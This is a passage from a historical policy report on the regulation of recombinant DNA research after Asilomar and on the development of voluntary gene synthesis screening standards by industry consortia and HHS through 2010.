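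The council appointed a review board of a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a community worker, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended that the city allow the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council agreed in February.

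Radicals at the time of Asilomar had complained that molecular biologists were deciding for everyone else how much risk was acceptable. In Cambridge, a board of seven outsiders with no experiments waiting accepted rules nearly the same as the NIH Guidelines, although the council it advised could have said no. This is good evidence that the Guidelines were acceptable to informed members of the public. It is weaker evidence that any particular containment level was right, since the board started from a finished federal document and the hazards were as speculative as before.

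Chira reports that workers in a Harvard laboratory believed the pause had kept them from pursuing a discovery that researchers at the University of California made in the spring of 1977. Many Harvard professors resented this, though George Wald, an emeritus professor of biology, thought the pause had usefully brought the issue to the public's attention.

Other jurisdictions then made the NIH Guidelines mandatory. Talbot lists Princeton in New Jersey, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, Berkeley and Emeryville in California, and the states of New York and Maryland. Such a law can bind companies as well as universities, and a town council does not have to write its own rules for airlocks and weakened bacteria. The council must still decide whether to refer to one edition of the Guidelines or to whatever edition is current. If it chooses the current one, NIH can relax the local law without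 a local vote.

### The bills of 1977 and 1978

The prospect of many different local rules alarmed universities and gave Congress another reason to act. Fredrickson counts 12 bills on recombinant DNA in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, whereas Talbot counts 16 in 1977 alone. The proposals ranged from a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment to licences for researchers and laboratories, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982). Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced the first two bills in February 1977. Only two bills got through full committee, and neither reached the floor of the House or Senate.

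The Senate bill, S. 1217, began as the Carter administration's proposal, which followed the interagency committee's recommendations. Kennedy introduced it on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote it radically. His version would have moved oversight of the research from NIH to a new federal commission. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the commission would have licensed research facilities and sent teams to them. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that six of its 11 members would have been non-biologists. Each institution would also have needed a local committee, with non-biologists unconnected to the institution making up a third of its members. Kennedy wanted states and cities to remain free to set stricter rules.

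The House bill, H.R. 11192, was much narrower. Representatives Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers sponsored it, and a subcommittee staff memorandum explained the draft (Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*). The bill would have applied the Guidelines' sections on containment and experiments to everyone, public or private, for two years. It left out the section on roles and responsibilities, which dealt with NIH's grant procedures and made no sense for a company. Instead, the health secretary could have inspected laboratories, suspended the department's grants, sought a court injunction and imposed a civil penalty of $5,000, which the drafters intended mainly for work without federal money. The secretary could also have revised the rules, as long as they still protected health and the environment. A separate commission would have studied long-term policy.

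The sponsors of the main bills accepted the NIH Guidelines as the safety standards and argued about who should enforce them. Zimmerman claims that nobody had ever disagreed about the standards, which would in every case have been the Guidelines. This is slightly overstated, because a bill for a complete moratorium would have suspended the research instead of regulating it.

The worst of these arguments was over local rules. Under the House draft, a city could keep a stricter requirement only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. Harvard thought uniform national standards were essential, and it formed a group called Friends of DNA with two other universities. The group hired a representative in Washington and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Environmental and public-interest groups lobbied just as hard on the other side. In June 1978 congressional aides told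 Chira that the Senate would probably not pass a bill unless it let federal rules override at least some local ones, which Kennedy opposed. They also said Kennedy was losing interest in his own bill.

Meanwhile the alarm was fading. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that the bills were advancing just as some of the people who first raised the alarm had become convinced the research was safe. Those scientists organised against the stricter provisions, above all Kennedy's. Zimmerman attributed much of their opposition to ignorance of administrative law, but admitted that the 1977 bills had so much procedural detail that they attracted endless amendments. He worked for the committee, so his admission about the bills is more persuasive than his complaint about the scientists.

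Fredrickson also changed his position. Zimmerman quotes him as calling the interim bill "the most promising solution yet proposed" for setting national standards. After the bill failed and NIH revised the Guidelines, Fredrickson wrote that he hoped nobody would revive the effort, because "medieval features" of the early bills kept reappearing in later ones. Stevenson tried once more in January 1980 with S. 2234, which would have required only that people not covered by the Guidelines notify the health secretary of their work. Congress did not act on it.

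### A voluntary scheme for companies

With no statute covering companies, NIH then had to decide what to offer them. In May 1979 its advisory committee, the RAC, voted nine to six, with six abstentions, that institutions without NIH funds should have to comply with the Guidelines. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, chose to continue with a voluntary scheme, and NIH added it to the Guidelines as Part VI in January 1980.

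A company that joined could register its projects and ask NIH to interpret a rule or certify a new combination of host and vector. It could also have NIH check the membership of its biosafety committee. Talbot reports that 51 companies had registered their committees by 1983. Companies also voluntarily asked NIH for permission to exceed the 10-litre limit on cultures, which was too low for any manufacturer. NIH approved such requests for large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin (another hormone) and interferon.

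Joining required little change from an established drug company, which already used similar precautions to prevent contamination of its products. It also offered some legal protection, because the Office of Technology Assessment expected that a court deciding whether a company had been negligent would look first at the Guidelines. A company that had ignored them would almost certainly lose on that point, though following them did not guarantee a win. The Patent and Trademark Office added another incentive. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that the government had no statutory power to make a privately funded laboratory comply, but could process its patent application faster if the laboratory certified that it was complying.

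Trade secrets were the main obstacle. The Freedom of Information Act makes federal records available to anyone who asks, with an exception for proprietary information, and companies wanted to know whether the exception applied before they submitted anything. Under Part VI, a company could first show its papers to the department's freedom-of-information officer, who gave an informal opinion on whether the government would have to release them. If the officer thought it would, the company got them back. The RAC also discussed industrial applications in closed session. Both arrangements weakened the review. A company could withhold important information even when the department disagreed that it was secret, and some RAC members refused to attend closed meetings.

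The RAC also had no specialist in industrial fermentation until January 1981, although it began considering applications for factory-scale work in September 1979. It could not punish anyone. From September 1980 a company's own biosafety committee decided whether its plant met the required level, and RAC members could visit only to gather information. One of them, the lawyer Patricia King, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the RAC gave companies its approval without having any authority over them.

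The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but there was so little inspection that this does not prove much. It worried more about firms that had yet to enter the field. They would be behind their competitors and would not remember the years when legislation had seemed inevitable, so they might be more willing to take shortcuts.

### Expert meetings and the polyoma experiment

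The rules were already becoming easier to follow by the time companies joined. Fredrickson admits that within six months the Guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to start an epidemic. NIH had also provided no procedure for changing the Guidelines, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

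In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Further meetings covered viruses and plant diseases, where the case for relaxing the rules was less settled.

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, set out with colleagues to test the danger directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice would become infected if working viral DNA escaped from the bacteria. An opponent of the experiment sued to stop it in May 1977, but the court refused an injunction in March 1978, finding that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences of such work. The team reported in 1979 that mice fed the living bacteria had not caught the virus. The experiment addressed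 one of the most feared possibilities, that a laboratory bacterium could deliver a tumour virus, but it tested only one virus in one host species.

Critics thought NIH was moving too fast. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, told Chira that the agency was weakening the rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and had no programme for assessing the risks. Others suspected it of hurrying to lower the levels before Congress could write them into law. Talbot denied this and said the proposals were older than the pending bills. King was right that NIH had no such programme. It proposed its first formal plan for assessing risks in April 1979, after the first major revision had taken effect. The revision therefore rested mostly on expert judgement, as the original levels had, though this time the experts included people who studied infectious disease.

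### From lower levels to exemptions

NIH issued the revised Guidelines in December 1978 after two rounds of public comment and two hearings. Fredrickson says they took effect on 2 January 1979, while Johnson gives 22 December, the date of publication. The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It also enlarged the RAC to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or occupational health. Each local biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

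The revision also supplied the missing procedure for making changes. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee would debate it in public, and the director would decide, having first satisfied himself that it posed "no significant risk to health or the environment". NIH used the procedure about every three months. The larger changes came quickly:

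| Date | Change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | Less physical containment for much of the work with K-12, and less paperwork for NIH | About 80 percent used K-12 |
| November 1980 | No federal registration or review if the Guidelines already gave a containment level | About 97 percent of permitted experiments |
| July 1981 | Exemption for work with K-12 and a few other hosts | K-12 alone accounted for about 80 percent |

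By the spring of 1981, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of both physical and biological containment.

The end of central review removed a safeguard, because outside experts sometimes noticed what an applicant had missed. One application to the RAC did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A member who knew the species pointed this out, and the committee turned the application down. After November 1980, the researcher's own institution had to do most of this checking. NIH knew of only three violations by then, none of them dangerous. But a science writer who had spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 reported that among the younger researchers it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

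In April 1981 the RAC considered a proposal to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. It came from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had helped to organise the Asilomar conference. A working group disagreed. In December NIH published two drafts, one from the RAC based on a revised proposal by Baltimore and one from Susan Gottesman, who had chaired the working group. Gottesman's draft kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and kept prior review for certain experiments. The RAC chose it by 17 votes to three in February 1982, and NIH adopted it in April. The committee had by then accepted that most of the research needed little or no containment, but it still wanted NIH to be able to enforce the rules for the rest.

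### The levels abroad

Britain wrote its own rules at about the same time. Fredrickson contrasts the long American code with the British approach, which set minimum rules and let a central body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, develop them case by case, much as judges develop common law. The interagency committee surveyed other countries in 1977 and decided that the research did not need a treaty. Fredrickson took the proposed American revisions to China in June 1978.

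Differences between national rules could matter commercially. Two European groups gained about a year's head start while the American Guidelines prohibited cloning hepatitis B virus. Some European companies could also use species of bacteria under conditions that the United States did not allow. The Office of Technology Assessment found only scattered examples like these, not enough to show that the Guidelines put American industry as a whole at a disadvantage.

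NIH could influence foreign laboratories through its grants. Its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) required NIH-funded research abroad to follow the host country's rules. If the country had none, an NIH-approved biosafety committee or an equivalent body had to review the work, and the host government had to accept it in writing. In both cases, the safety practices had to be reasonably consistent with the American ones.

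### What remains of the 1976 rules

The 1994 edition still had four laboratory levels, now called BL1 to BL4, and added parallel scales for plants and large animals. The number of biological containment grades had fallen from three to two. Experiments were sorted by who had to approve them. A few needed approval from the RAC, NIH and the local committee, others from NIH's recombinant DNA office and the local committee, and a third group from the local committee alone. For a fourth group, the researcher only had to notify the local committee when starting work, and the rest were exempt.

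Some of the Asilomar triggers remained, but with weaker safeguards. The 10-litre mark for large cultures still applied in 1994, but exceeding it required only the local committee's approval. By then NIH also permitted the cloning of toxin genes, and its own office had to approve an experiment only if the toxin's median lethal dose (the amount that kills half the animals tested) was below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. That would be seven millionths of a gram for a 70-kilogram person.

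The rule on coverage remained the same in principle, so a company without NIH support for recombinant DNA research could still choose whether to comply. The definition of that research has since widened. The 1994 edition covered synthetic DNA once it was joined to a molecule that could reproduce in a living cell, which left it unclear whether a molecule built whole by a machine was covered. By the April 2016 edition (NIH (2016)), the title referred to "Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules". NIH has also given up some duties that other regulators already perform. In 2018 it proposed to stop registering trials that put genes into patients and to change the RAC's role, and it did both in 2019.

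The extension to synthetic molecules governs what NIH-funded laboratories do with synthetic DNA, but it does not require the company that made the DNA to check who ordered it or what it encodes.

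## 2001 to 2010: synthesis companies write screening rules and the government issues guidance

NIH added synthetic molecules to the title of its Guidelines in 2013. By then some companies that made these molecules had been checking their customers and orders for about ten years, although no law required it.

### Poliovirus, smallpox and the first checks

In 2002 Cello, Paul and Wimmer, three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported that they had made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Epstein and colleagues explain that this did not surprise specialists because in 1981 David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and his student Vincent Racaniello had found that mammalian cells given a DNA copy of the virus's genetic material produced the virus. But Baltimore and Racaniello needed the virus to make the copy, whereas the Stony Brook team needed only its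 published sequence and DNA from a commercial supplier. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that he meant the work as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

Blue Heron Biotechnology, a gene synthesis company in Bothell, Washington, was among the first to check its orders. John Mulligan founded it in 1999, according to Epstein and colleagues, or in 2001, according to Jonathan Tucker's article "Double-Edged DNA" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2010). At first the company checked only that its customers were genuine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, it also began to check what customers ordered, and it agreed to test Blackwatch, a screening program that Craic Computing was developing in Seattle.

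Blackwatch compared each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and reported a "hit" if it found a close match. A company expert then assessed the sequence, checked the customer's identity and confirmed that the intended use was legitimate. The company kept the database on its own premises, because sending an order to an outside database might have revealed a customer's confidential design.

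One order from July 2009 shows why a person had to look at the hits. A Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 percent of the genome of Lujo, a haemorrhagic fever virus that scientists had discovered in Zambia less than a year before. The laboratory wanted two genes for the virus's coat proteins, presumably to develop a vaccine. Blue Heron reviewed the order and filled it. Tucker reports that by early 2010 the company had found many pathogen sequences in its orders but no customer with malicious intent. Screening may have deterred such customers, or none may have tried, so the record cannot show how much protection screening gave.

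In 2004 George Church, a synthetic biologist at Harvard, circulated a proposal to compare all orders for synthetic DNA with the sequences of known select agents. He also called for licences for synthesis machines and their chemicals, and for a clearinghouse that would investigate matches, look for related orders at other companies and alert the police to suspicious ones. Customers with a legitimate need for select agent DNA could obtain approval in advance. Without a clearinghouse, a supplier would not know which orders others had refused. In 2010 Tucker was still proposing a way for suppliers to share this information. Companies hesitated to share customer information because of antitrust law and trade secrets, although he estimated that pathogen sequences made up only about 1 percent of the market.

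In December 2004 Congress passed the smallpox statute, which included the 85 percent similarity clause and a minimum sentence of 25 years. Synthesis companies worried that they might unwittingly help someone commit a serious crime by filling an order that looked ordinary. They later set out to write their own rules, partly in reaction to this law.

The companies also had their reputations to protect. In May 2006 some participants at a synthetic biology conference in Berkeley proposed that companies screen orders and report suspicious ones to the police, but the meeting did not formally vote on the idea. The next month *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had used an invented company name to order a piece of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. The piece was 78 base pairs long, about one part in 2,400 of the genome, and scientists had helped him choose a sequence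 that would minimize the hazard. Some biosecurity specialists pointed out that buying a short fragment was only the first step in a complicated process. But the newspaper also reported that many companies screened their orders only sometimes or not at all, and the story led to calls for regulation.

### A consortium of volunteers

That summer Blue Heron and six other companies in the United States and Europe formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis (ICPS). They wanted to harmonise their screening and have sound regulation in place before anything bad happened. According to Epstein and colleagues, they also wanted to lobby for clear rules and prevent more laws like the smallpox statute. The scientists at Asilomar had been in much the same position when lawyers told them who might regulate their laboratories if they did not act.

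The ICPS and the FBI ran a trial called the Synthetic Biology Tripwire Initiative. According to Tucker, by October 2007 companies had an agreed way to report suspicious orders to the bureau. The consortium's members had agreed that common rules were needed, but they had not created an organisation that could maintain them. The consortium relied on volunteers who had their own companies to run, and it gradually became inactive.

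### The 2009 dispute over human review

Five German companies had already formed a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007. A year later, at a workshop in Munich, its members agreed not to compete over biosecurity and to share the cost of a screening system. They circulated a draft code of conduct in 2008.

Under the code, a company would automatically compare each order with GenBank, NIH's public database of DNA sequences. A human expert would determine the closest match, and if it was concerning, the company would investigate the customer before making anything. Many companies already did this. The cost of the experts was a problem, and it became a greater burden as the price of synthetic DNA fell.

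In the summer of 2009, the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed screening orders without expert review. Software would compare each order with a frequently updated list of sequences related to virulence, a microbe's ability to cause disease. This would be quicker and cheaper, and companies would not have to work out what each matching gene did.

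Critics objected that the proposal was less thorough than the screening many companies already performed. An expert who examines an unfamiliar match can notice something that the compilers of a fixed list did not think to include. *Nature* called the disagreement a "standards war". By September the two companies had backed down, although Tucker reports that they kept meeting secretly with other large suppliers to write an alternative to the IASB code.

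The association finished its code on 3 November 2009 at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The final text required a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess every hit. Lok reports in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that participants also debated whether a company should try to find out what a suspicious gene does, which would help it judge the risk, but left the decision to each company. Edward You of the FBI, who attended, told Lok that everyone was struggling with the question and that nobody could settle it in a hotel conference room.

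The five members and Generay Biotech of Shanghai adopted the code, but Blue Heron and GeneArt declined. Both had told Lok that their existing practice was not very different from the code. The dispute had begun over whether to pay human experts, but by the end the two firms were objecting to leaving important technical decisions to a future expert group that would not answer directly to the companies.

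The IASB also planned to check that companies followed the code by certifying them every year, investigating complaints and perhaps sending them fake orders with pathogen sequences to test their screening. Companies that followed the code could display a seal of approval on their websites. These outside checks would have given customers a reason to believe a company's claim that it screened orders.

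### The protocol of 19 November 2009

Sixteen days after the Cambridge meeting, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its Harmonized Screening Protocol. In its launch announcement, International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the group put its members' share of worldwide gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent. The protocol had five parts:

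- Companies would screen the complete sequence of every gene order, and the proteins it might encode, against a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database.
- They would establish the identity of every customer and confirm that they could lawfully deliver the genes, with special attention to orders for select agent genes.
- They would keep all screening, customer and order records for at least eight years.
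- They reserved the right to refuse any order and to notify the authorities of problematic ones.
- They would obey the laws on making, possessing, transporting, exporting and importing their products.

Software would find the hits, and a human expert had to review them. The expert could accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. DNA2.0 and GeneArt had therefore agreed to human review, which they had proposed abolishing a few months earlier. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium later said that the five companies first met as a group in September 2009, the month the proposal for fully automated screening collapsed.

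Accounts differ on when the protocol required companies to refuse orders. Tucker writes that they had to reject any order that encoded an infectious virus or a working toxin on the select agent list. If screening found a match to something less than a complete select agent, he writes, the company would investigate the customer, and if it found grounds for suspicion, it had to deny the order and notify the police. According to the announcement, companies would only pay special attention to select agent genes and have the right to refuse orders.

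The protocol was also less uniform at the start than its name implied. All five companies had agreed what to do after a hit, but according to Epstein and colleagues, the consortium was still compiling its shared database when it announced the protocol, and each company used its own in the meantime.

The content of the IGSC protocol was otherwise almost the same as that of the IASB code. According to Tucker, the main difference was in how they were written. Any interested company could help draft the IASB code, whereas five large suppliers wrote the IGSC protocol in private and kept control of future changes. Smaller companies feared that the consortium would ignore their interests. Their concern was reasonable, since a rule that costs a large supplier little can be expensive for a small one, and companies that write a private threshold do not have to consult the competitors expected to follow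 it.

### The government's advisers and the interagency group

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity approved a report on the synthesis of select agents, and the government formally received it in March 2007. The board wanted the government to develop common standards for screening orders, interpreting uncertain matches, checking customers and keeping records, and to require companies to follow them. It also recommended that recipients of federal money buy only from companies that complied. But it said a suitable regulatory framework would be hard to develop, because scientists did not agree on how to define a sequence associated with a select agent or on the best way to screen for one.

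The White House convened an interagency working group in June 2007, and the group chose voluntary guidelines that it would test for a few years. Officials wanted rules they could easily revise, and they feared that binding ones would hamper research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. They therefore set aside the legal duty to screen and the funding condition that the board had recommended.

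In October 2007 a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies set out similar policy options without choosing between them. One was to require companies to use approved screening software, and another was to have an official at the customer's institution vouch for the customer.

The interagency group's draft appeared in the *Federal Register* on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC protocol, with HHS as the lead agency. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) recommended that companies selling double-stranded DNA check each customer's identity and affiliation, consult government lists of people and organisations they must not deal with, and look for "red flags" such as a request to mislabel the package. A company with no unresolved concerns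 would then screen the sequence. If a concern remained after further inquiries, the company should call the nearest FBI weapons of mass destruction coordinator.

The draft covered sequences from select agents and, for foreign orders, from agents on the Commerce Control List. It applied only to orders of at least 200 base pairs. Companies could investigate other sequences, but HHS did not list them because scientists were still learning what makes an organism dangerous.

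### How best match works

Closely related organisms share much of their DNA, including the "housekeeping" genes that every cell needs to stay alive. A rule that flagged everything similar to a select agent would flag many harmless orders. HHS warned that this would waste screeners' time and might lead them to miss a real hit. It recommended the "best match" method, which flags a sequence only if the known sequence closest to it belongs to a regulated agent.

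Suppose a laboratory orders a housekeeping gene from a harmless soil bacterium. The software searches GenBank for a stretch of 200 base pairs and finds that it is 99 percent identical to the gene in the harmless species and 96 percent identical to the version in the anthrax bacterium, a select agent. The company would have to investigate under a rule that flagged anything at least 90 percent similar to a select agent, but not under best match, because the harmless species is the closer match.

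Another customer orders part of an anthrax toxin gene. The ordered sequence is 100 percent identical to the anthrax sequence and only 60 percent identical to the nearest match from any unregulated organism. Because the best match this time is a select agent, the company asks the customer what the DNA is for.

Best match uses only the ranking of the scores. If the closest select agent sequence is 45 percent identical to the ordered sequence and nothing else in the database exceeds 40 percent, the software still reports a hit, even though such a weak match may mean nothing. Best match removes many false alarms caused by shared genes but not all false alarms, and HHS recommended that companies employ people who could assess doubtful matches.

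The draft applied the method to proteins. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, each of which stands for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Several groups can stand for the same amino acid, so different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Translation can begin at any of three positions on either strand, which gives six possible translations. The draft recommended comparing all six with GenBank's protein sequences. A stretch of 200 base pairs contains 66 complete groups of three, which is why the documents refer to sequences of 66 amino acids. If a select agent and an unregulated organism tied for the closest match, the draft did not count the sequence as a hit.

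HHS had practical reasons to favour best match. Companies could use free public tools, the method would improve as scientists added sequences to GenBank, and nobody had to set a similarity cutoff. Two companies that screened the same order should get the same answer. The officials who kept the select agent list would still decide which organisms were dangerous.

The drawback of best match was that a dangerous pathogen missing from the list would not cause a hit. The American Association for the Advancement of Science held a workshop on the draft in Washington on 11 January 2010, and Tucker reports that critics there considered best match weaker than either industry standard for this reason. They cited the SARS virus, which officials had left off the list to avoid impeding public health research, and recently emerged haemorrhagic fever viruses. Lujo virus was presumably among the latter, so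 the order that Blue Heron's experts reviewed in 2009 might not have caused a hit under the government's method.

Some commentators asked HHS to adopt "top homology", in which a person examines every match above a chosen level of similarity. HHS replied in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) that this method would work only with clear criteria for when a match should lead to further checks, and that nobody could yet write them. It rejected an official database of dangerous genes for a similar reason. Epstein and colleagues add that restricting DNA from an organism could seem illogical when no rule restricted the organism itself.

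HHS's view of the science was well supported. A National Academies study published in August 2010 found that biologists could not yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. This was a reason not to impose one definition of danger on every company, but it did not show that companies gained nothing by having experts look beyond the list, as some already did. HHS partly conceded this by allowing companies to use any method they considered at least as good as best match, and by praising those that screened for more than it asked.

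### The 200 base-pair figure

In the draft, 200 was both the minimum size of order that a company should screen and the screening window for longer orders. HHS explained that anyone could readily order shorter DNA as oligonucleotides, and that it had written the draft for companies that made genes. The figure roughly marked the boundary between selling oligonucleotides and making genes, and HHS did not claim that a sequence became dangerous at that length.

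HHS received 22 responses to the draft, and sequence screening drew more comments than any other subject. Some commenters thought the minimum length for screening was impractically low and wanted companies to screen only orders of 1,000 base pairs or more, but a larger number wanted no minimum. Participants in the January workshop had called the minimum arbitrary. Epstein and colleagues write that the final guidance agreed, though HHS's actual wording was that the limit was "not scientifically justified".

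HHS therefore dropped the minimum length, and its final guidance, published on 13 October 2010, recommended screening every order for double-stranded DNA. The guidance still left out oligonucleotides, because HHS thought that making a dangerous agent from them was harder and that screening them would significantly burden their suppliers.

The final guidance kept the figure of 200 base pairs, but as the length of each stretch to compare instead of the minimum length of an order to screen. A company should now compare the whole sequence of a 150-base-pair order, which the draft would have exempted. For an order of 600, it could compare positions 1 to 200, then 2 to 201, and so on, for 401 overlapping stretches. Each stretch is compared as DNA and in six translations into protein, so the order can require about 2,800 comparisons. A hit in any of them should lead to further checks. HHS gave no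 new biological reason for keeping 200, but companies had to set their software to some length, and 200 was already in the draft.

Readers continued to treat 200 base pairs as the minimum order size for screening. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) still described IGSC members as screening orders of more than 200 base pairs. This may have been shorthand or may have reflected what the companies were doing, but the government no longer recommended that minimum. HHS did not shorten the screening window until 2023.

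### What else the comments changed

The draft had listed unusually large or repeated orders as a red flag. HHS deleted this red flag after customers and suppliers replied that such orders were normal business. HHS also broadened the guidance from commercial suppliers to anyone who makes double-stranded DNA and distributes it to customers. The guidance distinguished the customer who places an order from the "principal user" who will work with the DNA, since they are often different people. A principal user with no employer to vouch for them and no publications could supply references.

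HHS turned down requests for a list of approved customers because the list would have needed constant updating and companies would have had to reveal whom they sold to. It also declined to create an appeals process for refused orders, on the grounds that companies could already refuse orders for many reasons.

The next table compares the three texts. Both federal versions were voluntary.

| | IGSC protocol, November 2009 | HHS draft, November 2009 | HHS final guidance, October 2010 |
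|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Agents on several national control lists, including the select agent list and the Australia Group's list | Select agents and, for foreign orders, agents on the Commerce Control List | Same as the draft |
| Screening window | Complete sequence of every gene order | 200 base pairs, in orders of at least 200 | 200 base pairs in longer orders, and the whole sequence of shorter ones |
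| Matching rule | Comparison with the consortium's database and a public one, using DNA and protein | Best match over 66 amino acids, with ties not counting as hits | Best match over 200 base pairs of DNA or 66 amino acids |
| Human review | An expert reviews hits and accepts the order, accepts it with further customer checks, or rejects it | In-house experts decide whether a hit is a true sequence of concern | Same as the draft |
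| Customer checks | Contact details, institution and national lists, plus independent verification and intended use for controlled sequences | Identity, affiliation, biosafety officer, government lists and red flags, plus intended use if there is a concern | Identity, affiliation, government lists and a shorter set of red flags, plus checks on the principal user if there is a concern |
| Record keeping | Eight years for screening, customer and order records | Eight years for orders, with no period given for hits and follow-up checks | Eight years for orders, hits, follow-up checks and old screening protocols |

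### Whether the government copied the industry

A reader could infer from the table that the government adopted an industry rule with small changes, and some of the people involved encouraged that impression. At the launch of the IGSC, Mulligan told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that the companies could "provide a model for regulation". In the final guidance, HHS wrote that it had developed its recommendations "in light of providers' existing protocols".

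Given the dates, officials are very unlikely to have copied the IGSC text. The interagency group had begun work more than two years before the protocol appeared, and the HHS official responsible signed the draft guidance on 19 November 2009, the same day the companies announced the protocol. Robert Mikulak of the State Department already knew roughly what the government guidelines would contain earlier that month, when he told Lok at the IASB meeting that they were similar to the IASB code.

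Officials could still have learned about the companies' plans in private. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium claimed it had consulted closely with the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State for more than three years. The companies also learned about the government's plans, as Mulligan expected the protocol to be consistent with government guidelines not yet published. According to Tucker, the two sides did not formally coordinate their work but talked enough to keep the results largely compatible.

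Some of the similarities come from older laws. Both texts required companies to keep records for eight years because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges under the statute on biological agents. Both relied on the select agent list because it already had legal force. Two groups working separately could easily have made the same choices.

Neither explanation accounts for the basic procedure, in which a company checks the customer and the sequence, has an expert examine any hits, and then asks what the DNA is for. Blue Heron had been working this way for years, and by the middle of the decade many other companies also screened voluntarily, though their methods differed. HHS designed its draft guidance to fit easily into such systems at minimal cost. The government therefore appears to have adopted the industry's general practice as advice, but not the IGSC's document.

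The public comments provide the clearest evidence that companies directly influenced the guidance. HHS dropped the 200 base-pair minimum partly because most suppliers already screened every order, and it removed the red flag for large orders after companies and customers explained that these were routine. Dropping the minimum made the guidance stricter and removing the red flag made it more lenient, but both changes brought it into line with what companies were already doing.

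The government departed from the industry by endorsing best match in its final guidance. Some people in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted. One participant in the January workshop had warned that if the government endorsed best match, companies that wanted fast and cheap screening would adopt it, and their competitors would have to follow to keep their prices down.

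Tucker reported this warning but argued elsewhere in the same article that screening cost too little for a company to gain a price advantage by skipping it. He also expected large customers to favour suppliers that screened, as the drug company AstraZeneca already did. His cost argument is hard to reconcile with the warning, because if screening was so cheap, GeneArt and DNA2.0 would have had little reason to propose replacing human experts with software. The argument is more convincing for automated screening, where each additional order costs little to screen, than for expert review.

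The industry's trade bodies received the draft more warmly than the complaints might suggest. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO) called it "an important initial step". On the day of the workshop, the IGSC announced that the draft was largely consistent with its own protocol and that it would test and implement the details that differed. Later in 2010, an IGSC representative told the presidential bioethics commission that the protocol achieved the draft's objectives, according to Technology Networks' *IDT Presents at Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues*.

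The consortium later claimed, in a statement quoted by Epstein and colleagues, that it had responded to the 2010 guidance "by publishing the first version" of its protocol. That version came out almost eleven months before the final guidance. The statement may refer to the revised protocol of 2017, which the consortium wrote partly to help companies comply with the HHS guidance. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* likewise describes the protocol as giving practical detail to companies that wanted to follow the guidance.

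The companies had a legal reason to describe it this way. If someone used a company's DNA in an attack, a court might ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. Tucker thought following government-approved guidelines would protect the company from liability. That probably overstates the protection, but a company in court would rather point to a federal standard than to one it had written with its competitors.

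## 2011 to 2024: voluntary guidance becomes a condition of federal funding

HHS could not require companies to follow the 2010 guidance. In 2015, two policy researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a non-profit genomics centre, tried to find out how many companies were following it.

### Voluntary compliance by 2015

Carter and Friedman (2015), in *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity*, judged the guidance reasonably successful and concluded that a large majority of the industry complied. They spent a year and a half talking to companies, policy makers and others with an interest, and held a workshop in Washington in April 2015. These conversations could show what companies said they did, but not how often their screening missed something. The two researchers were also not entirely detached, since Friedman had helped write the 2007 report on policy options, and the J. Craig Venter Institute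 describes the HHS guidance as a modified version of one of those options.

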